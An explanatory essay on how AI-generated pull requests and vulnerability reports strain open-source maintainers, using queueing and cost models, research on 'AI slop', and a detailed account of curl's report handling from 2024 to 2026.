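# When AI-generated contributions exceed what open-source maintainers can review

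## How outside contributions reach a project and who checks them

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and change. Much of it grows through contributions from strangers, who send in code changes, report bugs and warn of security flaws. Each project has maintainers, who review these contributions and have the authority to accept or reject changes. AI tools have made contributions very easy to produce, but reviewing them still takes a person's time, and many projects now receive more than their maintainers can properly read.

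### A code change, from bug to merge

*Lifecycle of a pull request*, part of the Python Developer's Guide, describes how to submit a bug fix to CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. The contributor searches the project's tracker for an issue, meaning a public report of a bug or a request, and files one if nobody else has. They copy the code, write the fix, add tests that show it works and run the complete test suite. Then they open a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, on GitHub, which hosts CPython and many other projects.

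Continuous integration (CI) first runs automated builds and tests on each proposed change to check whether the code compiles and whether anything that used to work has broken. The pull request then waits for a human reviewer. The developers ask for patience because many more people submit changes than are able to review them and "no one is employed to look at pull requests". A contributor who has heard nothing after a month may send a reminder, and a week later may ask for a reviewer on the developers' forum.

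Anyone who reviews the fix is advised to build the existing code, reproduce the bug, apply the change, confirm that the bug is gone and look for related cases the author missed. Reviewers usually ask for changes, and the contributor revises until the two agree or one of them drops out. *Accepting pull requests*, in the same guide, lists further questions for the core team to work through before it merges a pull request, which means accepting it into the project's code. The team considers whether anyone is still arguing about the issue, whether the change is acceptable at all, and whether the documentation and older versions of Python need changes too. It also checks whether the change will break programs that rely on the present behaviour and, if so, whether the reason is strong enough. Automated tests can answer very little of this. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the maintainer closes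 the pull request.

### A vulnerability report

People report security flaws privately, because a public description would help attackers before a fix exists. A vulnerability report is a claim that someone could exploit a flaw in the code. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that Stenberg leads, handled these reports as of September 2025. Its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week, and someone usually replied within an hour. Checking a claim took anywhere from hours to several days and usually occupied several members of the team. Nobody else could help, because only the team and the reporter could see the report.

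Most reports did not describe a security problem. Some described ordinary bugs, which the team moved to the public tracker. Stenberg called the confirmation rate, the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities, "a small fraction".

When a report is valid, the team and the reporter work out what triggers the flaw and what damage it could do, agree on its severity and draft a patch. If the severity is low or medium, the fix goes into the public code as an ordinary pull request with no mention of security. A fix for a more serious flaw goes in only about 48 hours before the next release, so that attackers have little time to study it. The team also writes an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and the versions it affects, and reserves a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. About a week before the release, it warns the developers of open-source operating systems,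 and on release day it publishes everything. Reporters could also claim a bug bounty, a payment for a valid report, until curl ended its bounty.

### What tests cannot judge

A passing test suite shows that the code does what the tests check. Maintainers also have to decide whether the change belongs in the project, whether it fits the existing design, and whether somebody will be able to maintain it for years.

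A pull request to OCaml, a programming language with a small core team, shows how much the two kinds of judgement can differ. In late 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of code to improve debugging of OCaml programs on the Mac. He had directed AI tools for several days and written none of the code himself. According to his own account, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, the code was clean, the documentation was in order and all tests passed. The maintainer Gabriel Scherer closed the pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, he objected that nobody had discussed the design beforehand, and that the project had too few reviewers for a change of that size and would have to maintain the result. Other developers were already working on the same feature elsewhere, and the AI had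 named one of them as the author of some files, which raised a copyright concern.

Reymont did not really dispute the mismatch. He wrote that maintainers want discussion and agreement before an implementation arrives, which he found incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, on a forum for Julia, another programming language, a package author wrote that he would refuse a 22,000-line pull request of the same sort, partly because he wouldn't have time to review it and partly because "I wouldn't be able to maintain the package any more."

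These changes were unusually large, but similar reasons appear in broader samples. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail* (2026) covers 600 rejected pull requests from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and submitting a pull request. Of these pull requests, 23% duplicated work in another pull request and 4% added features that the maintainers did not want. In a separate sample of 353 rejections, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected* (2026) attributes 35.7% to visible technical failures, such as failing tests, and 31.2% to process issues such as duplication, inactivity and being superseded by later work. No reason could be found for the remaining third, often because the maintainer had closed the pull request without comment, so technical failures could account for about one third to two thirds of the sample.

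### Who does the reviewing

Outside contributions are often checked by a single unpaid maintainer. In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, which Help Net Security reported in *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as a year earlier. Only 24% did the work as a paid part of their job. OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* also puts the unpaid share at around 60%. Some maintainers do not want to be paid. In Tidelift's survey, 16% of respondents were unpaid and said they preferred it that way.

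Open Source Security (2025) counted maintainers on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. About 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads in a month, and roughly half of those had a single maintainer. These projects have no other maintainer to take over reviews during a holiday or an illness, or to give a difficult change a second review.

Companies routinely build on this work. In a 2025 survey, 96% of organisations had maintained or increased their use of open source (Open Source Initiative, *Participate in the 2026 State of Open Source Survey*). A Harvard estimate, cited in Conffab's *Open Source is one person* (2025), puts the economic value of open source at $8.8 trillion. The outside components that a piece of software relies on, together with the people and systems that publish them, are usually called its software supply chain. A company that installs a single-maintainer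 package relies on one person's judgement of every change that strangers have proposed to the package.

### Effort as a filter

For a long time, so few reviewers could keep up with contributions because contributing was hard work. Mitchell Hashimoto developed Vouch, a tool that admits contributors on the word of trusted members. He writes that a newcomer had to understand the code, make the change and submit it, and that for more than 20 years this effort "naturally filtered out" many poor contributions from unqualified people (quoted in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*).

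When projects took contributions through mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the group's habits, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. These requirements were a crude filter that selected for engagement more than for quality and kept out people who might have done good work. The pull request was a deliberate attempt to lower the barrier.

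Maintainers also judged contributors by the effort they appeared to have made. According to LLVM's policy on AI tools, maintainers of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, would often review any change at all, because posting one showed that the sender might become a long-term contributor. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source maintainers at GitHub, similarly observes that clean code and a confident handling of complexity used to suggest that the author had spent time learning the project, but AI can now produce both in seconds. She describes a maintainer who spends 45 minutes on a thoughtful reply to a polished pull request, then gets either no answer or one that shows the contributor cannot explain the change.

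In *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* (2025), Sam Saffron, of the forum software Discourse, wrote that code now takes seconds to create but many hours to review. AIDev, a research dataset that *VeeReview* (2026) draws on, holds 932,791 pull requests produced by AI agents, from 116,211 repositories (online stores of a project's code).

Open-source projects received poor contributions before generative AI. GitHub points out that Mozilla and GNOME set up formal systems for sorting bug reports long before then, and automated scanners had already sent maintainers waves of dubious security reports. LLVM's developers say in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* that they had always received nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal rule against them. They wrote one after watching the volume grow during 2025.

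### Worthless submissions and valid ones

A project's review capacity is the number of submissions its people can judge properly in a given time. Once submissions arrive at or above that rate, the project has reached saturation, and maintainers must triage them, deciding which to read, in what order, and which to close unread. Two different kinds of surge in submissions can cause saturation, and discussions of AI in open source often treat them as one.

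In a worthless flood, most submissions are useless, and maintainers spend their time finding that out. In a valid flood, most submissions are correct and many would improve the software, but each needs a full review and, once merged, maintenance. A good way to detect junk would help a project facing a worthless flood but do almost nothing about a valid one. More capable AI could well make a valid flood worse.

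In *respectful open source* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt, who built a tool to help maintainers manage their notifications, describes keeping a fix for somebody else's project to himself after seeing a maintainer "drowning in issues and pull requests". Even when a stranger's fix is sound, he explains, a maintainer has to triage it, review it, check that nothing else has broken, and reply. ezyang, who has long experience of guiding outside changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch, adds in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026) that if a contributor takes weeks to respond, the reviewer has forgotten the details and must work them out again.

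A project's own maintainers can also be the source of large numbers of AI-drafted changes. Perl maintainers used AI to draft changes to their own libraries, which resulted in 575 pull requests in three weeks (*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*, 2026). Under their policy, a human maintainer reviews each one before merging it and treats it like a junior colleague's first attempt.

It is harder to say how much AI-written code is valid. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 57% of 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. But for three of the main agents, in 81% to 95% of cases, the person who merged the change had also set the agent to work. In large repositories the share fell to 44%. The overall merge rate is therefore a poor guide to how an independent maintainer would treat a stranger's AI-written fix.

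LLVM's policy has a "golden rule" that applies to both surges in contributions. Under this rule, the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on checking it. The policy calls anything that fails this test an "extractive contribution", a term it takes from the writer Nadia Eghbal. Even a correct change can fail if it is trivial or too tangled to check.

### What counts as AI slop

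Low-value AI-generated submissions are usually called AI slop. An accurate report written by AI is not slop in this sense. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) uses three properties from earlier research to describe slop: it looks competent but lacks substance, it takes far less effort to make than the same thing would without AI, and people can produce it in bulk. Slop differs from a hallucination, which is a false statement by a model, because a submission can be free of false statements and still waste the reader's time. Unlike spam, which has a commercial or criminal purpose, slop can come from someone who sincerely wants to help.

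Projects disagree about which AI-written contributions to accept. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) collects the rules that projects have written for contributors. The maintainers of pi-mono accept AI-written code but object to people who submit it "without understanding it". The developer of the game Mindustry promises to reject any pull request with a significant amount of code that is "obviously written by AI" and to block its sender. A contributor who had carefully checked every line of AI-written code could satisfy pi-mono's rule and still break Mindustry's.

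Maintainers' daily decisions show the same disagreement. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, gathered 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and read the reasons they gave. Some reasons were easy to verify: 42 pull requests did not build, and 76 duplicated another that was still open. In 92 cases the maintainer saw no value in the change. In 117 the only stated reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, most of them from two projects. Raskin and colleagues call AI slop a "recent, unstable notion" and rely on the maintainers' own labels. Their count will therefore include some sound changes from projects that reject all AI-written code, and will miss poor ones that maintainers closed without calling them slop.

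## Why a review queue stops keeping up

A project can take in more and more submissions with little visible trouble, then fall far behind after one more small increase. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, explains why.

### Waiting times near capacity

The simplest model needs two numbers. One is λ (lambda), the average number of submissions that arrive each day. The other is μ (mu), the project's review capacity per day. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a submission's arrival to the end of its review is

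1/(μ − λ) days.

The average time depends on spare capacity, μ − λ, and doubles each time spare capacity halves. The table shows the average time for an imaginary project that can review 5 submissions a day. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 day | 4 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 days | 9 |
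| 4.75 | 95% | 4 days | 19 |
| 6 | over 100% | no stable average | grows by 1 a day |

If maintainers can review 5 submissions a day, an increase from 4 to 4.75 arrivals a day adds less than a fifth to their work but quadruples the time from submission to completed review. At 6 arrivals a day, the backlog keeps growing by one submission a day.

A queue forms even at 4 arrivals because submissions bunch up. If two arrive on Monday and eight on Tuesday, the reviewers cannot use Monday's idle hours for Tuesday's work. Near capacity, they have few idle hours to catch up after a busy spell.

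In the model, submissions arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly around a steady average, and one reviewer, or a team working as one, takes submissions in the order they arrive. Nobody withdraws, and the queue can grow without limit. Real submissions often come in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula suggests. Closing submissions unread shortens the average wait, but reading them in a different order does so only if the reviewer can tell in advance which reviews will be quick.

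Fixed capacity is probably the least realistic assumption, because people under pressure change how they review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

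The backlog did not grow forever, because the company let most changes skip this kind of review. The share of merged pull requests with a written human comment fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. These were employees' changes, and the hours include some time spent writing code, so the case is only a rough test for open source. The queueing model would be wrong about a project that ran close to capacity for months while keeping its waits short and its reviews thorough, without closing more submissions unread than before.

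### The cost of each valid report

Waiting time doesn't measure the quality of the submissions. Suppose that checking a vulnerability report takes c hours and that a share p of reports, the confirmation rate, turn out to be valid. The team must check 1/p reports on average to find a valid one, so finding each valid report takes c/p hours.

If each report took 3 hours to review, a figure chosen only for illustration, a team would spend 18 hours per true finding when one report in six is confirmed, and 75 hours when one in 25 is. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fall at curl, from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. A team with 15 hours a day for this work would still review five reports a day, but it would go from four or five true findings a week to about one every five days.

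Maintainers have to do most of the work of reviewing a contribution before they know whether it is any good. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined the AI policies of 209 projects and found several, including NumPy and SciPy, that allow AI-written code but forbid AI-written bug reports. Tests can catch some bad code, but a report of a bug that does not exist looks just like a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it.

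The simple formula overstates the damage if invalid reports take less time to dismiss than valid ones take to confirm. Suppose a valid report takes 6 hours to review and an invalid one takes 1 hour, which are also invented figures. Review time per valid report then rises from 11 hours when 1 in 6 reports is valid to 30 hours when 1 in 25 is, a little under triple instead of more than quadruple. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) provides some evidence for quick dismissals. It finds that maintainers closed rejected pull requests from four of five coding agents faster than rejected human ones. But this is elapsed time, not hours of effort, and a fast rejection may also mean that nobody reviewed the work carefully.

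### When maintainers stop opening reports

Let V be the number of hours maintainers would willingly spend to get a valid report. If a report has probability p of being valid and takes c hours to review, the expected gain from opening it is pV hours. A rational reviewer opens it only if pV is greater than c, or equivalently if p is greater than c/V.

Suppose, for illustration, that a confirmed report is worth 40 hours of maintainers' time (V) and reviewing any report takes 3 hours (c). Review then breaks even when 7.5% of reports, or about 1 in 13, are confirmed. If 1 in 6 is confirmed, maintainers gain an average of about 3.7 hours per report they open. If only 1 in 25 is confirmed, they lose an average of 1.4 hours per report and would do better to ignore the queue. They may stop reviewing before the rate falls to 7.5% if they have more useful work to do.

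Robles and German apply much the same test to pull requests as LLVM's golden rule, with a threshold that differs between projects. They count three possible returns from a review: a useful change, protection of the project's design, and a newcomer who may become a regular contributor. Now that polish is weak evidence of effort, maintainers can expect less from reviewing a stranger's pull request. Outside code may also be losing value, since maintainers with their own agents can write more code themselves, as *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) points out.

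V can also be very large. If missing one flaw would lead to 1,000 hours of emergency work, the threshold drops to 0.3%, and it makes sense to read nearly everything as long as the team has the hours. Much of the harm from a missed flaw falls on the software's users, so a maintainer who counts only the project's own losses will stop reading sooner than users would want.

Good reporters lose out too. If someone's reports are valid nine times out of ten, 3 hours spent checking one yields an expected 36 hours of value. But if maintainers can't tell this person from the rest, they judge the report by the confirmation rate of the whole queue and close it unread. An established reputation probably helps a little, but a careful newcomer doesn't have one. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) reports that, among bug-bounty reports with nearly identical content, reporters with higher reputations tended to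 get slightly better results.

Rules meant to keep out junk can also drive away skilled people. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model a race between honest researchers and attackers to find the same severe bugs. Requiring things like a deposit or a working demonstration raises costs for researchers but not for attackers, who never submit anything. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to about 9. If handling reports costs the company nothing, its total expected costs rise by 9%, because attackers win the race more often. The stricter rules lower total expected costs only when the burden of handling reports exceeds a threshold, which is higher when a breach would cost the company more.

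Maintainers can do better than one threshold for every submission if they can sort submissions before reading them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses simple features, such as size and file type, to predict which agent-written pull requests will be laborious to review. Flagging a fifth of the pull requests catches 69% of the laborious ones. But this method predicts only c, not p or V, and a laborious change may be one the project badly needs.

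Review capacity may shrink as the queue gets worse. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model of scientific journals. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious work used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate, and AI makes it easier. To discourage imitation, the editor has to give strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more. This makes reviewers' time less useful, and because they volunteer according to how much their time contributes, they offer less of it. Beyond a certain point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it. That reduction would not occur if the editor could see quality directly, so in this model volume alone does not cause the harm.

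Bergstrom and Gross (2026) write in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that journals cannot attract more reviewers by raising wages, because reviewers are unpaid. The same is true of most open-source projects, although maintainers, unlike journal reviewers, often use the software they maintain and so have their own reason to continue.

The threshold argument would be much weaker if maintainers kept reading every report with the same care after their confirmation rates collapsed, even when they had better uses for the time. It would also be in doubt if unknown but careful reporters were taken as seriously as before.

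### Why valid floods behave differently

In a valid flood, p stays high. If 90% of reports are valid and each takes 3 hours to review, finding a valid one takes only about 3.3 hours, so by the threshold argument the maintainers should open every report. But with 6 reports arriving a day and capacity for 5, one a day goes unread. About 90 of every 100 unread reports would be valid, compared with 4 in a worthless flood where 1 in 25 is valid, so the maintainers can't safely drop any of them.

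Each submission may also take more hours to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. When reviewers are near capacity, even a modest increase in review time can cause much longer waits. If each review in the imaginary project took 11.8% longer, capacity would fall from 5 a day to about 4.5. With 4 submissions still arriving each day, the average time to a decision would rise from 1 day to 2.1.

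*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes two cases that show why review takes extra hours. By October 2026 curl was receiving many accurate AI-assisted reports, but they were often hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. On the security mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". A duplicate report can be correct and still add nothing, so a high share of reports can be confirmed even when few contain new findings. Someone must still understand each duplicate well enough to match it with the earlier report.

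### Review time as a shared pasture

Baltes and colleagues describe AI slop as a tragedy of the commons, which helps explain why people keep sending submissions to a project that cannot handle them. The idea comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In his example, each herder gains from putting one more animal on a shared pasture, but the overgrazing harms everyone who uses it, so the herders' individually sensible choices ruin the pasture. In open-source software, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor may gain a bounty or a fuller public record of contributions, while somebody else does the checking.

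The argument assumes that reviewers' time is limited and shared, that contributors benefit even from work they have not checked, and that contributors bear little of the burden. The evidence comes mainly from the same researchers' earlier study of 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News, in which one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The study included only discussions in which developers had used the phrase "AI slop", so it is poor evidence of how common the problem is, though good evidence of how it feels to people who have it. Raskin and colleagues found pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop in only 76 of 10,000 popular repositories, and about 42% of those pull requests were in two repositories. Even allowing for unlabelled slop, this gives little support to the idea that maintainers everywhere are overloaded.

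A more basic objection is that the pasture in Hardin's example is open to everyone, whereas maintainers can close a pull request, block an account or stop accepting outside work altogether. Baltes and colleagues partly answer this by citing Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who documented communities that kept shared resources in good condition by making and enforcing their own rules, and they argue that projects can do the same. But enforcing rules also takes maintainers' time, and refusing outside work turns away useful contributors.

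The comparison with overgrazing also overstates what some contributors have to lose. Herders eventually suffer when their pasture fails, but someone who sends one generated pull request to each of 50 projects may never need any of those projects again. That makes the problem closer to pollution than to overgrazing. The analogy fits a large number of valid reports even less well, because each accurate report benefits the project and its users as well as the sender.

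If the commons account is right and private gain is the main cause of worthless submissions, fewer should arrive when a project removes the reward or makes contributors do more of the checking. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026, and by October invented security reports had largely disappeared. This fits the account, but AI tools also improved during those months, and accurate reports kept coming without a bounty.

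### What maintainers get back from users

Maintainers also need a reason to keep working. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at institutions including Central European University and the Kiel Institute, models how that reason changes when AI agents come between maintainers and users. In "vibe coding", as the paper uses the term, an agent chooses and combines open-source packages, and the person who wanted the software may never read the documentation, report a bug or learn which packages are in use.

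In the model, a developer commits resources to building a package before knowing how good it will be. After finding out, the developer decides whether to commit more to publish and maintain it. The return depends on the number of users and the reward per user, which includes reputation and job offers as well as money. AI reduces the resources needed to build new software, but it also reduces the contact with users that produces the reward.

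While only developers use AI, more projects get started and the average quality of published packages rises, though the number published stays the same. In the long run, users turn to AI as well. Koren and colleagues assume that developers' reward then falls in proportion to the share of use that goes through AI. If that share is 70%, the number of published packages falls by 70%. With their preferred values for the other quantities, users end up about 36% worse off, despite having better tools.

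The fall is this large because rewards drop much more than costs. At a 70% share, AI lowers the cost of development by about 12%, enough to offset an 11% fall in the reward per user, but that reward falls by 70%. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, about 84% of maintainers' returns would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts.

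The paper's main real example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling websites. Its creator reported that documentation visits had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. But Tailwind depended unusually heavily on those visits. Unpaid and salaried maintainers may continue for reasons that have little to do with website traffic.

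Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out teams and companies that sell software to many clients, and treat packages as differing only in quality. They also take one important quantity, how readily users switch between packages, from research on video games. For an overloaded project, the most important omission is the work of review. The model treats a bug report as welcome contact with a user that takes the maintainer no effort to read. In practice, a project could lose its readers and sponsors while receiving more reports than ever, so the model may understate the pressure on maintainers.

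If the supply of good new packages grew while most package use went through AI and maintainers still relied on direct contact with users, that would be strong evidence against the model. A shrinking supply would not be enough to confirm it, because overloaded review could also make maintainers quit. Comparing projects that depend on visits and sponsorship with projects that have salaried maintainers would help separate the two causes. Lost contact with users should harm the first group much more, whereas a review overload should harm both.

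## One project in detail: curl's vulnerability reports, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, curl received a flood of worthless vulnerability reports, followed by a flood of valid ones. The same small team handled both, and its leader, Daniel Stenberg, published figures throughout.

Curl had offered a bug bounty since 2019. Researchers sent reports through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws privately. By early 2024 the project had received 415 reports, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team confirmed 64 of them as vulnerabilities, about 15%, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were useless, but they had never caused much trouble because the team could dismiss them almost as easily as spam. Their senders, hoping for a reward, had typically searched the code for suspicious patterns or run a basic scanner.

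### Reports that looked genuine

Language models made bad reports look much better. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The overflow was supposedly in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, but it did not exist. The user had a decent reputation on the site, and the report was detailed and well written and came with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked exactly where the overflow happened. The replies contained more inventions, and he closed the report that afternoon.

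An earlier made-up report took far less effort to dismiss. A user claimed that somebody had leaked the fix for a serious flaw the day before curl was due to announce it. The report mixed up details of older flaws. The user said they had found the problem with Bard, then Google's chatbot, so the team closed the report without much research.

Some reports also came with invented evidence. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines an example in which the supposedly faulty function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the record of a session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, is fabricated. Asking reporters for evidence does little against such reports, because someone on the team still has to check whether the evidence is real.

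*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by July. The team was receiving about two reports a week and classed roughly 20% of them as AI slop. Excluding those would raise the confirmation rate to only about 6%, so they can't explain the whole fall from 15%. Stenberg had also noticed more bad reports with no clear sign of AI, although he often suspected it.

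Three or four of the seven team members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Stenberg worked on curl full-time and could absorb a few wasted hours, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

### Disclosure, bans and ridicule

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a vulnerability would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions, and the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, Stenberg added that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI's help.

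By July Stenberg considered bans fairly ineffective, because a banned user could open a new account the next week. HackerOne also lowered users' reputations when projects rejected their reports, but newcomers had little reputation to lose. Others suggested charging a fee and refunding it if the report was sound. Stenberg thought this hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. He was also wary of ending the bounty, because that would put off some skilled researchers and might not stop the many people who sent bad reports but sincerely believed they were helping.

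In the autumn, curl began to receive useful reports made with AI. The researcher Joshua Rogers ran a set of AI tools on curl's code and sent the project a long list of possible flaws. Stenberg soon merged 22 bug fixes based on the list, and Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, later counted 49 completed pull requests. By mid-December, researchers had used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to publish, according to Stenberg's weekly email, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

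The worthless reports also kept coming. The curl team received six reports through HackerOne that week, twelve in the week covered by Stenberg's email of 20 December 2025 and nine in the week covered by his email of 27 December. It confirmed two of these 27. One report was 736 lines long.

In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. Curl had received 20 reports that year by 16 January, when Stenberg reconsidered in an email his habit of mocking bad reports in public. One sender had told him that he had "ruined their professional life". Stenberg found this exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias, but it reminded him that the senders were often misled people who might learn from a mistake. He still believed that ridicule was one of the better ways to tell people not to report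 flaws they didn't understand, though the number of reports that month is little evidence that it worked.

Curl ended the bounty at the end of January. The Stack reports Stenberg's totals as about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Curl's HackerOne page listed 82 resolved reports and $16,300 paid. The payment figure is almost certainly incomplete, because Stenberg had already put total rewards above $70,000 in early 2024 and above $90,000 in July 2025.

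### Why the reports improved

When curl ended the bounty, it also moved vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Only eight reports arrived in February, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's email of 27 February 2026. Either change may have caused the drop. In *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), he wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address yet.

GitHub's reporting system worked poorly for curl. It sent the full text of private reports by email, which is not a secure channel. The team could not publish rejected reports, label reports as slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, and new reports began to arrive immediately.

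These reports were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that slop was no longer a problem by April. The confirmation rate had recovered to about 15 to 16%, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs. Nearly all reports showed signs of AI, and they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

Better tools look like the main cause of the sudden rise in report quality. Stenberg, posting as bagder, said as much when asked about it on social media, replying, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact dropped its bounty a month earlier, which may have helped by discouraging people who only wanted money. But when Stenberg asked maintainers elsewhere, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. The poll was informal, and maintainers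 with similar experiences were probably the most likely to answer.

### More valid reports, more work

The higher confirmation rate added to the team's work. If a team receives two reports a week and 5% are valid, it handles a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks. Curl received seven reports in the week covered by Stenberg's email of 11 April 2026. At that pace, with 15% valid, the team would handle a real vulnerability about once a week.

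Better reports also take longer to handle, according to Stenberg's slides. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, so tools that write patches would save only a small part of the team's effort.

In late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. Halfway to the next release, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for it, a record. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on reports. He had long worked about 50 hours a week and was now working more, and his wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his teammates. The team tried to clear reports as fast as they came in because a growing backlog of unchecked reports was stressful too.

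So, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*, the project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. Issues and pull requests stayed open, and curl delayed its next release by two weeks to allow time for any backlog in August.

The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed pull requests for new features, worked on parts of the code they had neglected and filled gaps in the documentation. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He received only one report, at his private address, and ignored it. He had thought worried companies might buy support contracts to be covered during the break, but none did.

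He also expected a rush of reports when the form reopened. The first came after 30 minutes, but curl received only seven that week, and one of them described a real flaw, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August 2026. At the rate he had given in May, curl would have received more than 30 reports during the break, so most people had evidently not saved theirs up. Some may have lost interest, and others may never have looked for flaws while the form was closed. At the start of August, Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited from the break, though he said he would be surprised if they had.

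The maintainers' load was soon heavy again. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the next release would come a few weeks early because of one vulnerability graded HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four grades (LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL). The project had given that grade only twice since 2021. The release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

Some reporters also contributed code. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, analyzed curl's code with AI tools for about a year, and their work led to 35 published CVEs. They also wrote several dozen changes to curl. Stenberg had only good things to say about them in *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), and credited the company's skilled people as well as its tools.

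According to Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026, about 10 new reports a day began to arrive one weekend that month. He had hoped to catch up that Saturday, but the reports kept arriving into the following week, and he spent most of it sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. Each one took hours or days to handle, so a team of this size could not have kept up for long.

### Why curl does not ignore AI reports

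People who object to AI often advise Stenberg to ignore the "slop", by which they mean any report made with AI's help. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replies that these reports are now typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed. Although no law obliges an open-source project to fix its flaws, curl has a reputation for security to protect, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

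Refusing reports made with AI would also have meant refusing every report. Stenberg says that curl received hundreds of reports within a few months and that all of them involved AI to some extent. He can usually tell from their language, length and detail. He may have missed a few exceptions, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

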